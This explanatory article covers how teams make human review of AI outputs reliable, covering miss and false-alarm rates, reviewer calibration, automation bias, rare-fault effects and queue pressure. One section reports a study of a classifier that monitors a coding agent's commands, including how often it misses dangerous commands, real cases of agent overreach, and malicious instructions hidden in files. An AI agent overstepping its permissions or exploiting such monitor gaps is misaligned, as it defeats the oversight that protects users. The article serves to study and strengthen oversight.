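# How teams make human review of AI outputs reliable: comparing difficult cases, calibrating reviewers, naming decision owners and recording exceptions

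## What does a team do when it reviews AI outputs, and what would make the review reliable?

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it. The output may be a letter to a client, a summary of a medical record, a piece of code or an answer to a question about benefits. Organisations do this because AI systems make errors that their builders cannot fully remove, and sometimes because of regulation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

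Review is part of the wider work of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from psychology, computer science, philosophy and law, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a professional norm, and intervening means acting when the comparison reveals a risk. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people check single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which they watch a system's results in bulk over weeks and perhaps retrain it. In both cases, the researchers insist that an organisation has to assign people to the job explicitly and train them for it.

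Assigning a person to review AI outputs does not guarantee an effective review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only where it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against mistaking the presence of a human for the exercise of human judgement. A reliable review would stop most of the bad outputs and let the good ones through, whoever is on duty.

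### One review step, from arrival to decision

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, runs this kind of review on Caddy, an AI assistant for its advisers. *Building Caddy* (2025), from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), describes the process. An adviser puts a client's question to Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. A supervisor reviews the draft, and if they approve it, the adviser receives the answer and talks to the client. Otherwise, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the software's guide, *Introducing Caddy*. Citizens Advice required the check for every AI answer from the outset, according to Stanford Law School's description of the pilot. At SCVO's session, an audience member asked whether the money would be better spent on staff training. The speaker, Stuart Pearson,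 defended the supervisor as a safeguard against AI errors, but said there were plans to automate responses that prove consistently correct.

In a hypothetical team, six reviewers check the answers that an AI system drafts to the public's questions about benefits. A full check takes 4 minutes and each reviewer has 6 hours a day for checking, so one reviewer can check 90 answers a day and the team can check 540.

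Each answer joins the queue of outputs waiting for review, along with the question that prompted it. A reviewer compares the answer with the written standard, a document that uses rules and examples to define an acceptable output. Parts of this comparison are close to mechanical. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, about testing AI models on questions about SNAP, the American food benefit, starts with a question that has one right answer, the maximum benefit for one person ($292 at the time). A short program can look for that figure. Propel adds that defining a good answer is usually not so simple. Most of a reviewer's 4 minutes goes on the parts that no program can look up, such as whether the answer fits this client's question.

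The reviewer then approves the answer, changes it, rejects it, or passes it to someone with more knowledge or authority. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes a tool that pauses an AI agent before it acts so that a reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond to it directly. The documentation doesn't list passing a case to someone else, so a team that wants that option has to add it.

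Editing outputs can take up much of a reviewer's work. The Money Advice Trust, a British charity, had advisers try out AI-drafted letters confirming the advice a client had received. Its *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that, of more than 500 letters across two pilots, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. The British government page *Caddy* reports early results from a randomised trial of Caddy, in which 80% of answers were good enough to pass on without revision, and drafting, checking and returning an answer took about 4 minutes. These figures are encouraging about workload but are weaker evidence about quality, because a high approval rate can come from either good drafts or lax checking.

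What the reviewer can see and do matters as much as the steps. An essay published by the Socio-Legal Studies Association (SLSA) lists conditions for meaningful review of AI-supported legal advice: access to the sources and their dates, an understanding of the system's limits, the power to reject or escalate, and a record of what the reviewer saw and did. Without these, according to the essay, the reviewer may be responsible without having practical control. In the benefits team, a reviewer who cannot open the rules behind a draft can still judge its tone and grammar, but has to trust the draft on whether the client qualifies.

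The figure of 540 is also a maximum, because it leaves no time for meetings, long edits or cases that a senior colleague sends back. If 600 answers arrive in a day, either 60 wait or the average check shrinks to 3 minutes 36 seconds. Such overload makes every written procedure harder to follow.

### Faults, misses and false alarms

A fault is a defect in an output that the review is meant to stop. What counts as a fault depends on the written standard. A wrong benefit amount surely would, but a clumsy sentence might not. A reviewer can err by approving a faulty output, which is a miss, or by rejecting a sound one, which is a false alarm. A client who acts on a missed fault may lose money, while a false alarm takes up staff time and makes a client wait longer for a sound answer.

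*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory, which deals with how well people pick out a signal from noise, to people who check AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer reports a fault given the same evidence. Better sources or more time might raise sensitivity. A stern email from management would more likely shift the bias, so that the team misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms.

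Suppose 50 of the invented team's 540 answers on one day contain a fault. An answer counts as rejected if the reviewer corrects it or sends it back.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound answers | 49 (false alarms) | 441 | 490 |
| Total | 89 | 451 | 540 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty answers that reviewers approve, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that they reject, here 49 out of 490, or 10%. Overall, the reviewers decided correctly on 481 of the 540 answers, or 89%. People who approved every answer unread would score higher, at 91%, because they would be right about all 490 sound answers, but they would miss all 50 faulty ones, 40 of which the reviewers caught. When faults are rare, the share of correct decisions mostly reflects how often reviewers approve answers, so a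 team needs both error rates to learn anything useful.

The opposite mistake is to count only the errors a reviewer catches. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either correct or contained a planted error, and the evidence that exposed the error was always visible. The models caught between 99% and 100% of the errors on average. But as the assistant's account of how carefully it had worked grew longer, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. Anyone who counted only the errors it caught would have rated that model an excellent reviewer. People may well react differently to a long explanation, but measuring their reliability also requires counting both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject.

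### Agreement and correctness

The table above assumes that somebody knows which answers are faulty. In daily work, nobody knows this yet, and the team has little to go on besides its reviewers' decisions. Even when several people read the same answer and agree, they may all be wrong.

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes how a review can go wrong. A public-service chatbot explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Neither is careless, but the first is judging accuracy and the second is judging usefulness to the reader. Tallam concludes that someone in authority has to decide what the chatbot is supposed to help people do before anyone calculates pass rates.

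Five of the six reviewers in the invented team now check the same answer against a written standard that requires accurate eligibility rules but has no rule about omissions. All five approve it, and the claimant still misses the deadline. In measurement terms, their judgements are reliable in the narrow sense of being consistent, but they are not valid, because they do not measure the right thing. A review that people can rely on needs both consistency and validity.

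Omissions are a problem in benefits work. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* mentions a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs on 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence in such a letter is true could miss what was left out.

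Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement. If the standard settles a case and two reviewers decide it in opposite ways, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of reviewers split on 10% of such cases, each of those cases has received at least one wrong decision. On the remaining 90%, both reviewers might be right or both might be wrong. A team can therefore use its agreement rate to estimate the minimum number of errors but not the maximum, whatever statistic it uses to express agreement.

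Examination boards have long had to distinguish accuracy from consistency. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual requires boards to make sure that their markers understand the criteria and apply them accurately, and a separate clause covers consistency regardless of who does the marking (Ofqual, *Online standardisation of assessors*). The same distinction holds for reviewing AI outputs because it is a matter of definition. Applying findings about how well markers perform would require more caution.

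*HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in language models, had a human reviewer check 64 outputs that an AI-assisted process had already labelled. The reviewer agreed with the labels in 57 cases on whether the output contained a definite error. Because the reviewer could see the labels while judging, the paper reports only agreement with the labels and doesn't claim that they are accurate. Many evaluations are reported less carefully. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 computational-linguistics papers in which people had judged long AI-generated texts. Only 46% reported how far the judges agreed, about 30% described how they settled disagreements, and around half gave the guidelines the judges used. Mei and colleagues don't consider a reported agreement figure sufficient evidence of quality, since low agreement can come from unclear instructions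 or from questions on which people legitimately differ. These papers are research evaluations, and workplace reviews may be documented better or worse.

### Four routines

Reviewers make mistakes for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Hard to Mark*, an Ofqual publication on examination marking, distinguishes four. A marker may not follow the procedure, for instance by leaving a page unmarked, or may misread a response through inattention. The response may give too little evidence of what the candidate meant, or the mark scheme may be too imprecise to decide between two defensible views. The counterparts in the benefits team are a source that the reviewer never opened, a misread amount, a question in which the client does not mention a partner, and a standard without a rule on deadlines. More care would prevent the first two problems, but it cannot supply a fact that the client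 left out or a rule that nobody has written.

Teams that want to make their review reliable tend to use some mix of the following routines.

- A specification clinic is a recurring meeting in which reviewers compare difficult cases and amend the written standard. The benefits team would bring the answer without a deadline, decide whether the omission is a fault, and add the rule with this answer as its example.
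- Calibration means having reviewers judge the same items, compare results and bring their use of the standard into line. If all six judge the same 20 answers, they may discover that one of them has been letting last year's amounts through.
- A decision owner is the named person who settles a class of questions and answers for the result. When reviewers split over whether an answer should encourage a client to appeal, the owner decides, and the client's advice no longer depends on who opened the answer.
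- Records of exceptions and failures cover the cases in which a reviewer or manager knowingly departed from the procedure or the written standard, and the faults that got through. They let the team find out which rules people keep setting aside and which faults its checks keep missing.

"Specification clinic" is a descriptive name, not an established one. Research teams that label data may hold adjudication meetings. Examination boards hold "standardisation" or "co-ordination" meetings, where, according to *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* (2009), the principal examiner briefs the markers and everyone discusses how the mark scheme applies to pieces of candidates' work. Ofqual's *Standardisation and awarding dates* also includes a "pre-pre standardisation" meeting, where senior examiners confer before the main preparatory meeting. Sometimes the practice has no name.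 Two members of Mei and colleagues' team built the checklist for their 284 papers in four rounds. In each round, they independently applied a draft to five papers, discussed their disagreements and revised the draft.

These meetings only partly overlap. An adjudication meeting can settle one case without changing the standard, and a standardisation meeting may mostly teach markers a scheme that others have already fixed, which is closer to calibration. A meeting is a specification clinic when difficult cases change the document. Exam marking shows traces of this too. In Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014), critics of the move to online standardisation complained that it cut off the feedback that the senior examiners who write the papers had heard directly from practising teachers at the old face-to-face meetings.

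## What do reviewers miss even when every output is put in front of them?

Reviewers who look at every output still approve faulty ones, and a recent experiment in software development suggests how many. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve or reject a command before it runs, so each permission prompt is a very small review step. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new default for most subscribers, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, blocks the commands it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment the company ran beforehand.

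### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

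Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the other cells of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, the testers caught 6. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

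Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Habit or fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who had already reached 50 prompts might also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

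With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but the set-up raises doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier probably didn't do that, since the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its staff, though it also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The developer Simon Willison is persuaded that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points to the 11% of commands that the classifier let through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's related claims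 about malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

The testers were also not a trained review team. Nobody had told them that their handling of the prompts was what counted, and none of their own code was at risk. The 13.6% therefore measures how well people check prompts that interrupt other work. It would be a poor estimate for the six reviewers in the invented benefits team, whose whole job is checking, although they too see one item after another, most of them fine.

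### Commands and plans

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the work plans the agent presents for approval.

One explanation is that people judge better when they already have a view on the question. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what they wanted. A single command is a technical step whose consequences may be hard to see, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of them in a day. If this is right, a team would do well to ask its reviewers fewer questions, each about something they understand, such as whether a client qualifies for a benefit.

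The two percentages don't prove it, because a rejection rate is not a catch rate. Let *p* be the share of items that are faulty, *c* the catch rate (100% minus the miss rate) and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

rejection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Users who catch every faulty command can have the same rejection rate as users who miss most of them. If 3% of commands are faulty and users reject exactly those, the rejection rate is 3%. It is also about 3% if 1% of commands are faulty and users reject 13.6% of those and 2.9% of the sound ones. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so we would expect a low rejection rate even from careful users.

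Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a fault. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, so the people who see them are a selected group. Comparing plan review with command review properly would require planting known faults in both and counting how many are caught.

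### Rare faults

In the experiment, the dangerous command was one among many harmless ones. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target in an image, has found that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The best test in a real workplace comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic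 and 12% in the laboratory.

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible in the images. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. While misses were more common in the clinic, false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although the drop in false alarms could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, this looks mostly like a shift in response bias. When people expect to find nothing, they need stronger evidence before they report something, and they stop looking sooner.

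Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have made the effect smaller. Laboratory studies can avoid this problem by changing only the share of targets. In one simulated baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting that share from 50% to 1% of trials raised the miss rate fourfold.

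Telling people to take more care may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried making to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. This is relevant to teams that plant known faults in a queue, although planting only a few will hardly change how rare faults are.

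All this evidence is about images. A reviewer of AI outputs mostly reads text and checks it against sources, and the effect may be larger or smaller there. If it does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of the faults as the AI system improves. In the benefits team, 50 of the 540 daily answers were faulty and the reviewers missed 10 of them. Suppose a better model brings the faulty answers down to 5 a day, and the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40% because faults have become so rare. The reviewers would then miss 2 a day instead of 10, so clients would be better off. But the six reviewers would together catch only 3 faults a day, down from 40, and each of them would typically go a day or two without seeing one.

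### Deference to the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available information contradicts it. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether doctors trained in AI are still prone to it when they are free to ignore the model.

In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, researchers gave 44 doctors six invented cases to diagnose with optional help from ChatGPT. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate a model's output. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model. Those assigned to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse,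 even though the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Both groups had access to AI advice, though, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it could not test whether the course helped.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists,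 it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI product was simulated. However, the opening run of correct suggestions is realistic enough, since a team that starts using a good AI system will see many correct outputs before the first serious fault.

There is some evidence that a warning next to the output helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, three of which came with flawed recommendations from ChatGPT. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The doctors who saw these cues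 scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. It also depends on the ratings being right, because a green light beside a faulty answer might well make a doctor less careful.

### Seeing the suggestion first

A suggestion can also change what reviewers think when there is no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 annotators, people paid to label texts. In the main part of the study, the annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw a language model's suggested labels.

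When annotators worked unaided, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed for an excerpt. When annotators saw the proposals, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw the proposals, which would change a researcher's conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

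The annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and did about as well on simple test questions, so they had not stopped paying attention. They also agreed with each other more, with all five agreeing on 8% of the model's proposed labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the screen already highlighted the proposals. A team that measures its reviewers' consistency after they have all seen the same AI answer may therefore be measuring the influence of that answer.

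Schroeder and colleagues don't claim that the aided labels were wrong. The task was subjective, the annotators were not experts, and the model's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme that a hurried reader overlooked. The danger is greater when a team uses the labels to evaluate the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though the model had not improved.

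This kind of anchoring is hard to tell apart from deference. An annotator who adopts a suggested label may have come to see the text differently, or may just have trusted the machine. Warnings about the machine's accuracy might reduce misplaced trust, but they would do less for an annotator whose own reading has already changed.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

People don't always follow a tool's recommendations, even at work and under pressure. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to pass on reports of possible neglect or abuse for investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed workers a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, it also displayed a "mandatory" flag, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval.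 The county later discovered that a technical error had fed wrong data into some of the scores, creating an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

The researchers compared the displayed score with the score the tool should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers referred almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the others. They referred 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those where the flag was wrong. When social workers visited the referred families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others in the same band, so the call workers' extra concern was often justified.

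The workers still had the call itself and the county's records, which often held the correct data, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped them handle the faulty scores, and wonder whether workers hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores, since giving weight to what the caller told them would have produced much the same pattern. The hotline also differed from a review in which nearly everything is fine, because workers passed about 45% of cases on and neither decision was unusual.

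The study is retrospective, and many of the errors in the scores were mild. Workers still followed more than half of the wrong flags, although the calls themselves may have justified some of those investigations. A "correct" score here means the score the tool would have calculated from the right data, and that score could also misjudge a child's risk.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information for specialists, also offers some reassurance. The researchers could barely distinguish clinical notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and took this as evidence that doctors were not copying its assessments. But a doctor who copies a correct assessment may write much the same note as they would have written anyway, so the finding is weaker evidence about what doctors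 do when the assessment is wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The call workers had something to compare with the machine's answer. A team can try to give its reviewers the same by having them record their own judgement before they open the AI's. Tallam, in the Hindustan Times, advises organisations that buy AI systems to ask whether evaluators judged the raw responses independently or after seeing a model's suggestions.

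When the task is labelling, the reviewer can easily read the text and choose a label before seeing the model's. Judging first is harder with a drafted letter, because a reviewer who writes the whole letter has no use for the draft. But the benefits reviewer could first read the client's question, look up the rules, and note whether the client qualifies, for how much, and what the deadline is. With those notes beside the draft, a missing deadline would be easier to spot. The method hardly works for a permission prompt, because the reviewer has little to judge until the command appears.

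The annotation study supports the first half of the remedy, because unaided people gave answers much less like the model's. Schroeder and colleagues did not test whether people who commit to a judgement first will keep it when they see that the model disagrees. There is also little reason to expect the method to fix the rare-fault effect, since a reviewer whose notes have matched the draft 200 times may start writing them carelessly.

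In the main part of the annotation study, people spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and between 66 and 91 seconds with suggestions, though some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions saved no time there, so a team doing similar work could drop them without slowing down. A team that wants both judgements has to spend time on the unaided one and then on the comparison.

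Suppose the notes add 90 seconds to the benefits reviewers' usual 4 minutes per answer. Each reviewer can then check about 65 answers a day instead of 90, and the team about 390 instead of 540. If 540 arrive, 150 are left unchecked at the end of the day. The team could keep the notes for one answer in ten, perhaps those where a mistake would harm the client most. It could then check about 520 a day, but reviewers would still see the AI's draft first on the other nine in ten.

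## Why do written review procedures give way when the queue is full?

The six reviewers in the invented benefits team can check at most 540 answers a day if each check takes the 4 minutes the procedure assumes. If 600 answers arrive every day, the backlog reaches 1,200 after four working weeks, which is more than two days' work for the whole team. The reviewers can avoid a backlog only by shortening the average check. At 1,000 arrivals a day, they would have to cut it to about 2.2 minutes.

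The written procedure probably doesn't cover what reviewers should do when the queue is full. It requires them to open the rule behind every amount, while a separate service target requires them to answer clients within a day. The team can do both with 540 answers but not with 600, so the reviewers choose which requirement to miss, usually one answer at a time and without discussing it.

### Delays at less than full load

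Delays begin well before the team reaches 540 answers, because answers don't arrive at even intervals and some take much longer to check than others. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a single reviewer who takes answers in order of arrival. Let *S* be the mean time for a check and *u* the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that the arriving work takes up. The mean time *T* that an answer spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is then:

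*T* = *S* / (1 − *u*)

The formula follows from two observations. An answer that finds *L* others ahead of it waits for all of them to be checked and then for its own check, so on average *T* = *S* × (*L* + 1). The answers still in the queue when it leaves are those that arrived during its stay, so *L* is the arrival rate multiplied by *T*. The arrival rate multiplied by *S* is the load *u*, so *T* = *S* + *uT*, which rearranges to the formula.

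The model assumes that answers arrive at random, that checking times also vary at random (many short checks and a few very long ones), and that the load stays the same long enough for the queue to settle. Real checks probably vary less than this, which would shorten the waits. Six reviewers who share a queue also do much better than one, because each answer goes to whoever is free first. With a 4-minute check and otherwise the same assumptions, the mean times in the system are:

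| Load | One reviewer | Six reviewers sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes (5 × *S*) | about 6 minutes |
| 90% | 40 minutes (10 × *S*) | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | 80 minutes (20 × *S*) | about 16 minutes |

So the wait before a check begins is shorter for the team than the single-reviewer formula suggests, but it still rises sharply as the team nears full load. It goes from under 2 minutes at 80% load to nearly 12 at 95%, and at 100% the queue never settles at a steady length.

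The same formula shows how much time hurrying saves. Suppose the single reviewer, at 95% load, cuts the average check from 4 minutes to 3.6. The load falls to 85.5%, and the mean time in the system falls from 80 minutes to about 25, so a 10% shorter check removes more than two-thirds of the delay. For the six reviewers, the time falls from about 16 minutes to about 6. A manager who looked only at turnaround times would mistake the shorter checks for a much better way of working.

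### Visible delays and invisible misses

Delays are easier to see than errors that reviewers miss. The screen shows how many answers are waiting, clients call to complain, and the weekly report shows whether the team met its target. An answer with a missed error looks like any other approved answer. The client may find out months later that they applied too late, or may never connect the lost money with the letter.

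On the invented day described earlier, 50 answers were faulty and the reviewers missed 10. If hurried checks raised the misses to 15, the number of approved answers would rise from 451 to 456. Nothing else in the team's daily figures would change except the turnaround, which would look better.

Reviewers learn from the same lopsided feedback. Only 50 of the 540 answers are faulty, so a reviewer who skips the source check on a randomly chosen answer has a 91% chance of missing nothing. Skipping the check saves a minute every time, and when it lets a fault through, the reviewer usually doesn't hear about it.

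The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called this kind of choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have time to be as thorough as they could be, so they keep adjusting how much they check. Safety researchers also distinguish work as written from work as done. The person who writes the benefits team's procedure pictures a reviewer with one answer to check and plenty of time, but the actual reviewer has 40 answers waiting. That reviewer knows from experience that drafts about the basic allowance are nearly always right, and opens the rules only when a question looks unfamiliar.

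Skipping checks when the queue is full is often sensible. If reviewers skip only the checks that seldom find anything, the team loses little. But they are guessing which checks those are, and they hardly ever find out when they guess wrong. Meanwhile, managers, auditors and others outside the team still read in the written procedure that a person compares every amount with its source.

The effort each decision takes probably also matters. Many tools let a reviewer approve an output with one click but require a written explanation to reject it. When time is short, approving becomes more attractive, so we should expect reviewers under pressure to miss more bad outputs and wrongly reject fewer good ones, on top of any decline over a long session. In signal detection terms, a full queue would then shift reviewers' response bias towards approval as well as lowering their sensitivity.

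### A software company that tripled its output

The most detailed evidence about AI outputs comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

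The number of changes per developer at the company doubled in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61.

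Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals, where a person approves without writing anything, stayed at around half of all changes, so their number rose with the volume. The share of changes reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

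Multiplying these percentages by the volume of changes weakens the impression that reviewers gave up commenting. The table does this for 100 changes in early 2025 and the 310 that replaced them. Its figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
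| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

He and colleagues found that the number of changes with a commented review rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about 3 changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and kept using it, while the extra work went through with a silent approval or without any person looking at it.

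A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing worth saying. Half of the changes were already approved without comment before the volume rose, so the practice didn't begin with the overload. But a reviewer who read twice as many changes with the same care should have found more to comment on, unless the additional changes were cleaner than the old ones. The study can't show whether the code improved or reviewers read less carefully.

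The time within which 90% of the company's changes went from the first saved work to a decision rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For changes that received a commented human review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Detailed reviews remained slower than before, and the overall figure recovered because a much smaller share of changes went through them.

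So reviews were delayed first, and the delays later eased because less was checked. Some of this reduction was policy, as the company began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. Openly deciding which changes don't need a human reviewer amends the procedure, which is different from reviewers quietly checking less. Both seem to have happened here, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall in human review.

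Volume seems to explain the thinner review better than trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month after the target was announced, and found that AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review. The AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the decision. If reviewers were approving AI code because they trusted it, we would expect less scrutiny. The researchers treat these comparisons as correlations, since they don't know how the company decided which changes to label. Darren Meyer of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, also blames the decline of human review on pressure to ship faster, though this is an informed industry opinion rather than a measurement.

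### Flat quality figures at the company

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, whereas we might expect it to rise if thinner review let more faults through. The share of proposed changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%. Within one or two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same place, but also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount. AI users seemed to be doing more work in general, not just more repairs.

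The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review that decides on merging has become more lenient. The share of changes that are reversed can fall just because the total number of changes grows faster. Reversals per developer did rise with AI use, by an estimated 1.4 times, against 1.8 times for all changes. A reversal also happens only when somebody notices a problem, connects it to a change and thinks undoing that change is the best solution. None of these measures covers security holes that nobody has found, or code that works but that the next developer won't understand.

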